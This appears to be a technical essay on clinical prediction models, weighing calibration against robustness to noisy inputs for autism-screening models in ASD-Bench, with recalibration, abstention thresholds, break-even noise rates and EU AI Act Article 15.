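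When outcomes arrive quickly, a hospital can keep checking a model's calibration. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models that predicted whether COVID-19 patients in New York would survive for 28 days. After every 500 patients, the system tested calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the error exceeded a limit. The updated models stayed well calibrated through successive waves of the pandemic.

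Updating a model only when necessary may be better than updating it on a schedule. Davis and colleagues recommended in 2017 that hospitals respond to periods of rapid drift instead of relying on annual updates. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes their later test of this approach on a model of kidney injury after heart catheterization. One retraining and two recalibrations over six years gave better calibration than leaving the model alone. Unnecessary updates can make a model worse because each one adds chance error. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports simulations in which updating made calibration slightly worse when the event rate was constant.

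While it waits for outcomes, a hospital can monitor the model's inputs. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems after deployment, found that calibration worsened earlier and further than AUC. The decline was more closely associated with missing or delayed data than with changes in the patients. Staff can detect and fix these data problems immediately, although the association does not prove that they caused the decline.

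Outcome data can mislead once doctors act on a model. Suppose a group of patients has a 20% risk without treatment, doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%, and treatment halves the risk. The hospital will observe events in 10% of the group and may conclude that the model overestimates risk. If it recalibrates the prediction to 10%, doctors will stop treating these patients, and their risk will return to 20%. Before recalibrating a model that guides treatment, a hospital therefore needs to know who received treatment and how much it lowered their risk.

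## For and against accepting moderate robustness when calibration is strong

In ASD-Bench, Singh and colleagues accept a model with moderate robustness if its calibration is strong. They argue that a clinic can use measures outside the model to manage its sensitivity to noise, and can send uncertain cases to a clinician while monitoring for changes in its patients. Most of the other arguments, on both sides, are inferences from studies that were not designed to test this trade-off.

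### What calibrated risks are worth

In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, a June 2026 editorial, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues argue that decision thresholds reflect values and that clinicians usually work within a range of acceptable ones. This makes calibration useful, because each clinic can apply its own threshold to the same probabilities. Suppose one autism clinic regards a missed case as five times as bad as an unnecessary referral, while another, with a long waiting list, regards it as only twice as bad. The first should refer children whose risk is at least 1/6, and the second those whose risk is at least 1/3. Both clinics can use a calibrated model from the first day. With a robust but miscalibrated model, each would first have to collect outcomes to find out which prediction corresponds to its threshold.

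Cabitza and colleagues also call calibration more robust and transportable than measures such as accuracy and F1. Those measures depend on how common a disease is, but so does calibration, and calibration often fails before the AUC does, as it did for the kidney-injury models in the veterans' hospitals. Cabitza and colleagues want researchers to check calibration near the decision threshold, but also to test robustness, validate models at other hospitals and monitor them in use, so they do not offer calibration as a substitute for robustness.

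Another argument for accepting moderate robustness is that rejecting a useful model also harms patients. RISED, for example, rejected all three types of model that its developers compared on synthetic patients, which would leave a hospital with none. The amount of harm depends on the alternative. Assuming tuned XGBoost made as many false positives as false negatives, it classified about 89% of the children in ASD-Bench correctly, and about 55% when Singh and colleagues added noise to the answers. Labelling every child positive would be correct for 60% of them, so XGBoost would remain more accurate than that policy until about 85% of records were noisy. But it would fall behind the default random forest, which is almost as accurate and barely affected by noise, once about 1.2% of records were noisy. The argument is therefore strong for a hospital with only one usable model but weak for one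 with several.

### Calibration on disturbed inputs

Calibration can make up for poor robustness only if the model stays well calibrated under the disturbance. Singh and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE) only on the original answers, so their results do not show whether it does.

Judging by its accuracy figures, XGBoost may be poorly calibrated on noisy answers. On the original answers, tuned XGBoost's average confidence for children was 84.8%. If it stayed at that level while accuracy fell to 55%, the gap between them would make the ECE at least 0.30. That is as bad as the ECE for adults of AdaBoost, which failed the screen. For XGBoost's ECE to stay near 0.02, its average confidence on noisy answers would have to fall to about 57% or lower.

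Calibration can fail completely when inputs do not match, as it did in Eniolade's kidney-disease models. Hekler and colleagues found a milder failure with temperature scaling, which helped on ordinary photographs but did harm on the most heavily corrupted ones. A hospital that chooses by calibration on clean data may therefore pick the method that does worse when conditions change.

Corso and colleagues found a link between robustness and calibration, but their calibration score included shifted data, so the link doesn't show that good calibration on clean data predicts robustness.

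A hospital can decide whether to accept moderate robustness in its own well-calibrated candidate models by recalculating their calibration on the altered records from its robustness test. It can also recalculate net benefit on those records, or the bounded log score if prevalence is uncertain.

### Repairing the inputs or the model

A clinic can remove some disturbances before they reach the model. Singh and colleagues describe the noise sensitivity of the models they accept as "externally manageable", and this is probably true for the noise in their own test. That noise turns answers of 0 or 1 into fractions, so a clinic could round each answer back to the nearer of the two. Rounding gives the wrong answer only if the noise moved the value by more than 0.5. At the three noise levels in the benchmark, this would happen to almost none, 0.6% and about 5% of answers. Even the last figure is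 half the rate in the mildest test with flipped answers.

Tuned XGBoost is more robust than the default random forest when the noise tests are excluded. Rounding would therefore remove most of the weakness that XGBoost's calibration was supposed to make up for, without retraining the model.

This supports the argument that stress tests can be unrealistically harsh, but the tests can also be too mild. The probable albumin mistake in Boston, where blood measurements replaced a urine grade, was worse than random noise because it affected every patient in the same direction. Many of the wrong values would also have fallen within the grade's range of 0 to 5, so a check for impossible values would have missed them. Such a check also can't detect when a parent ticks the wrong box, because both the right and wrong answers are allowed values. Since these checks miss some errors, a clinic has to find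 out which errors occur before it can claim to control them.

Singh and colleagues list more elaborate remedies but did not test any of them on noisy answers. One is certified smoothing, in which the model classifies many noisy copies of each record and the most common result becomes the prediction. This may not help a model that is right only 55% of the time on noisy copies, unless its developers also retrain it on noisy data. Another is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a neural network several times with random parts switched off and treats disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. Singh and colleagues applied it to the three transformer-type networks, but a clinic could not use it with XGBoost, which is not a neural network.

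Calibration is often easier to repair than robustness. Recalibration needs only local outcomes, whereas making a model tolerate faulty inputs may require new training data or a different type of model. On this view, the screen in ASD-Bench should put robustness before calibration, because it now rejects AdaBoost for poor calibration, which can often be repaired, and keeps models whose moderate robustness may not be repairable.

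Recalibration has risks when data are scarce. In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability*, Cavus (2026) trained up to 20 models on each of nine credit datasets, kept those with an AUC within 5% of the best, and applied three recalibration methods to each model. On two small datasets, where the models were already well calibrated and there were only 200 and 264 records to recalibrate on, recalibration increased both the ECE and the share of applicants on whom the models disagreed. It reduced both on five datasets where initial calibration was poorer.

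These are loan applicants, but Ebrahim's simulations of clinical data pointed to a similar risk. It comes mainly from recalibrating models that don't need it. Cavus counts an ECE above 0.010 as poor calibration, and AdaBoost's ECE for adults was 0.302, so AdaBoost has far more to gain from recalibration than to lose. A clinic would still have to check the recalibrated model on patients whose data were not used to recalibrate it.

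### How much noise the trade can bear

The trade has a natural exchange rate, which is how often the disturbance occurs. A model that is better on clean records and worse on noisy ones is the better choice overall only if noisy records are rare enough. The break-even point is

share of noisy records = lead on clean records / extra accuracy lost on noisy records

For children, tuned XGBoost leads the default random forest by 0.004 on F1. Noise lowers XGBoost's accuracy by 0.344 and the forest's by 0.006, a difference of 0.338. If XGBoost's lead in accuracy is also 0.004, it disappears when about 1.2% of records (0.004/0.338), or one in 85, are noisy.

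The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Break-even share of noisy or altered records |
|---|---|
| F1 lead treated as an accuracy lead | 1.2% |
| Accuracy lead estimated from F1, with equal numbers of missed cases and false alarms | 1.4% |
| XGBoost makes 13 fewer errors on the 503 children | 7.6% |
| A missed case costs five times as much as a false alarm, and noise causes only missed cases | 0.7% |
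| Same costs, but noise causes only false alarms | 3.6% |
| Equal shares of noise, flipped answers and removed features, as in the benchmark | 5.6% |
| Only flipped answers and removed features | none, XGBoost stays ahead |
| Checks at data entry catch 90% of noisy records | 12% before the checks |

The third row uses the favourable end of the 95% confidence interval from the earlier example, in which the two models disagreed about 30 children. At the unfavourable end, XGBoost makes nine more errors than the forest even on clean records, so it starts with no advantage.

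The kind of disturbance matters most. Noise favours the forest by 0.338 per record, while flipped answers and removed features favour XGBoost by about 0.06. If less than about 15% of the altered records contain fractional noise and the rest contain flips or removals, XGBoost stays ahead however many records are altered. This would be the case at a clinic whose form accepts only yes or no, because staff could not enter fractional values.

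An average rate also may not show when the errors occur. Noise in 1.2% of a year's records could mean a few bad records each week or a faulty connection that corrupts every record for four days. During those four days, XGBoost would be right about 55% of the time, which is worse than labelling every child positive. Average accuracy would be the same in both cases, but only the faulty connection would produce a cluster of errors that monitoring could detect and stop.

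Singh and colleagues recommend one model for general or controlled settings and another for noisy ones, but they do not say how much noise makes a setting noisy. The same calculation provides an answer for each age group, with accuracy again estimated from F1:

| Age group | General or controlled setting | Noisy setting | Accuracy lead of the first model | Break-even share of noisy records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
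| Children | XGBoost, tuned | Random forest, tuned | 0.004 | 1% |
| Adolescents | TabPFN | TabNet, default | 0.07 | 22% |
| Adults | TabTransformer, tuned | MLP, default | 0.02 | 8% |

For adolescents, TabNet is a weak alternative to TabPFN on clean records. The default random forest is more accurate than TabNet and lost no accuracy when noise was added. TabPFN's break-even point against the random forest is about 11%.

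Strong calibration can justify weaker robustness only when the more robust model is worse calibrated. That is not the case with XGBoost and the default forest, because the forest's ECE is slightly lower. XGBoost has only a small lead in F1 to offset its weaker robustness to noise.

AdaBoost and the tuned TabTransformer illustrate this trade-off for adults. Both classified everyone correctly on clean records. TabTransformer's ECE was almost zero, but noise lowered its accuracy by 0.243. AdaBoost lost only 0.003 but was badly calibrated. At the benchmark's costs of 10 for a missed case and 2 for an unnecessary referral, a clinic using the uncorrected AdaBoost would probably refer everyone, at an average cost of about 1.5 per person tested. If noise causes only missed cases, TabTransformer's average cost is zero on clean records and about 2.4 per person on noisy ones, which makes it the better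 choice when fewer than about 60% of records are noisy.

That large advantage disappears if the hospital can recalibrate AdaBoost. AdaBoost's disadvantage on clean records would fall to about zero, and TabTransformer would be the worse choice at any level of noise. A hospital should therefore compare the models after making whatever repairs it can to each.

### Sending uncertain cases to a clinician

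Abstention protects patients only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong. Singh and colleagues recommend using TabPFN with a rule that sends every prediction between 0.40 and 0.60 to a clinician. This range is centred on 0.50, but the weights they give to false positives and false negatives imply a decision threshold of 1/6, which is outside the range.

For a child with risk p, not referring has an expected cost of 10p and referring has an expected cost of 2(1 − p):

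| Predicted risk | Cost of not referring | Cost of referring |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 17% (1/6) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 0.8 |

The decision is hardest near a 17% risk, where referring and not referring have the same expected loss. Between 40% and 60%, referral is clearly better, so asking a clinician to decide adds little. If the clinic leaves the model's threshold at 0.50, a child with a 30% risk gets neither a referral nor a review, even though the expected loss from not referring is more than twice that from referring.

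The proposed range would be wrong whatever a clinician's review cost. Suppose a review costs c and always gives the correct answer. It is worthwhile whenever c is less than both costs in the table. At a risk of 40%, c must therefore be below 1.2, but a review is then also worthwhile for every child with a risk between 12% and 40%. If c is 1, the clinic should review children with risks from 10% to 50%. A range from 0.40 to 0.60 would make sense if the two errors were equally bad and a review cost 40% as much as an error.

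Moving the range would not solve the problem of confident errors. XGBoost may be sensitive to noise because its trees treat any answer below 1 as a no. If so, because noise lowers about half of all yes answers, a child with eight yes answers would be scored like a child with about four. The model could then predict a low risk with high confidence, and no rule based on predicted risk would catch the mistake.

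Conformal prediction, one of the safeguards Singh and colleagues suggest, can miss confident errors too. Among the Boston patients in Eniolade's study, abstaining whenever conformal prediction assigned no label would have caught many of XGBoost's failures but none of logistic regression's.

Even with a perfect abstention rule, clinicians would have to review at least 34 of every 100 noisy records, because noise makes tuned XGBoost wrong about an extra 34 of every 100 children. A clinic with few noisy records might manage this, but if a fault affected every record, switching the model off would be simpler.

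Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested abstention on intensive-care data. Their models predicted which of 25 conditions a patient had, using health records, chest X-rays or both. They removed patients step by step, starting with those whose predictions were most uncertain, and calculated the AUC among those who remained. The AUC should rise if the model abstains on the right patients. The table compares the ordinary AUC with the average over all the steps. MedFuse is a network that combines records and X-rays.

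| Model | AUC for all patients | Average AUC with abstention | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 0.014 |
| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 0.094 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 0.021 |
| MedFuse with temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 0.020 |
| MedFuse trained with more weight on rare conditions | 0.742 | 0.764 | 0.049 |

Low ECE did not lead to better abstention. The model with the lowest ECE had the largest fall in AUC. The last version in the table was the only one of the eight whose AUC rose, even though its ECE was more than twice that of the original MedFuse. Results varied widely between conditions, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

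Temperature scaling could not have improved abstention, because it does not change how patients rank by uncertainty. If a hospital refers a fixed share of patients, the model abstains on the same patients before and after scaling.

Lechuga López and colleagues blame poor calibration among patients who have the condition, but their evidence for this is weak. They calculated ECE separately for patients with and without each condition, and even a perfectly calibrated model does badly on that measure. If ten patients each have a 10% risk and one is ill, the prediction for that patient is 10% while the outcome is 100%, a gap of 90 percentage points. We would therefore expect a calibrated model that cannot identify most cases to have a high ECE among patients with rare conditions.

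A falling AUC doesn't necessarily mean that abstention has failed either, as this invented example of a perfectly calibrated model shows:

| Patients | Predicted and actual risk | Patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5% | 20 |
| 400 | 10% | 40 |
| 200 | 50% | 100 |

The AUC for all 1,000 patients is 0.78. If clinicians take over the 200 most uncertain patients, the AUC among the rest falls to 0.59, because the remaining patients have similar risks. But the share misclassified at a threshold of 0.50 also falls, from 16% to 7.5%, so abstention has worked as intended despite the lower AUC.

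The version with more weight on rare conditions may have succeeded because its deliberately inflated probabilities put the abstention range near the right threshold. Giving positive cases five times the weight in training multiplies the predicted odds by roughly five. A predicted risk of 50% then corresponds to an actual risk of about 17%, and predictions between 40% and 60% correspond to actual risks between about 12% and 23%. Abstaining around 50% would therefore select patients near a threshold of 1/6, which would suit ASD-Bench's error penalties. With a calibrated model, the clinic should instead move the abstention range to around 1/6.

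The intensive-care study did not alter the inputs or test the models at another hospital, so it cannot show how abstention performs under noise. It does show that a good AUC and a low ECE do not establish that abstention works. A hospital should measure the harm from errors among patients for whom the model does not abstain, on both clean and altered records, and add the burden of the reviews.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

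Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Nothing in it allows high accuracy to offset poor robustness, but the word "appropriate" leaves room for judgement about how much of each a system needs. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which Finck (2025) interprets as resilience against disruptions to performance. Backup and fail-safe plans can contribute to robustness, so a tested abstention rule might count. Article 15 does not mention calibration, although it refers to "other relevant performance metrics". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical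 devices. It also allows the Commission to limit Article 15 where product law already gives equal protection. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one supporting standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

### Conditions for accepting the trade

A hospital can defend choosing the better-calibrated but less robust model if it meets these conditions:

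- The hospital can name the disturbance and has measured how often it reaches the model. If the break-even point is 1.2%, staff would have to check about 250 randomly chosen records and find no noisy ones to be 95% confident that the rate is lower.
- The advantage on clean records is larger than chance would explain, and it remains after the hospital has recalibrated the more robust model.
- The model's net benefit, averaged over clean and disturbed records in realistic proportions, is higher than that of the best alternative and of treating everyone or no one.
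- If the model is worse than those default policies on disturbed records, staff can detect the disturbance and stop using the model before it affects many patients.
- If the hospital relies on abstention, it has centred the range on its own threshold, tested it on disturbed records and given clinicians time for the reviews.

Tuned XGBoost does not meet these conditions for children if fractional noise can reach the model, because its lead over the default random forest is too small to distinguish from chance and the forest is equally well calibrated. If the clinic rounds the answers, XGBoost becomes a reasonable choice, but using it no longer means accepting weaker robustness. For adults, TabTransformer could meet the conditions when compared with an uncorrected AdaBoost if the clinic had no outcome data for recalibration. The clinic would first have to show that fewer than about 60% of its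 records were noisy and that staff could detect the noise in time, because TabTransformer would miss most positive cases in noisy records.
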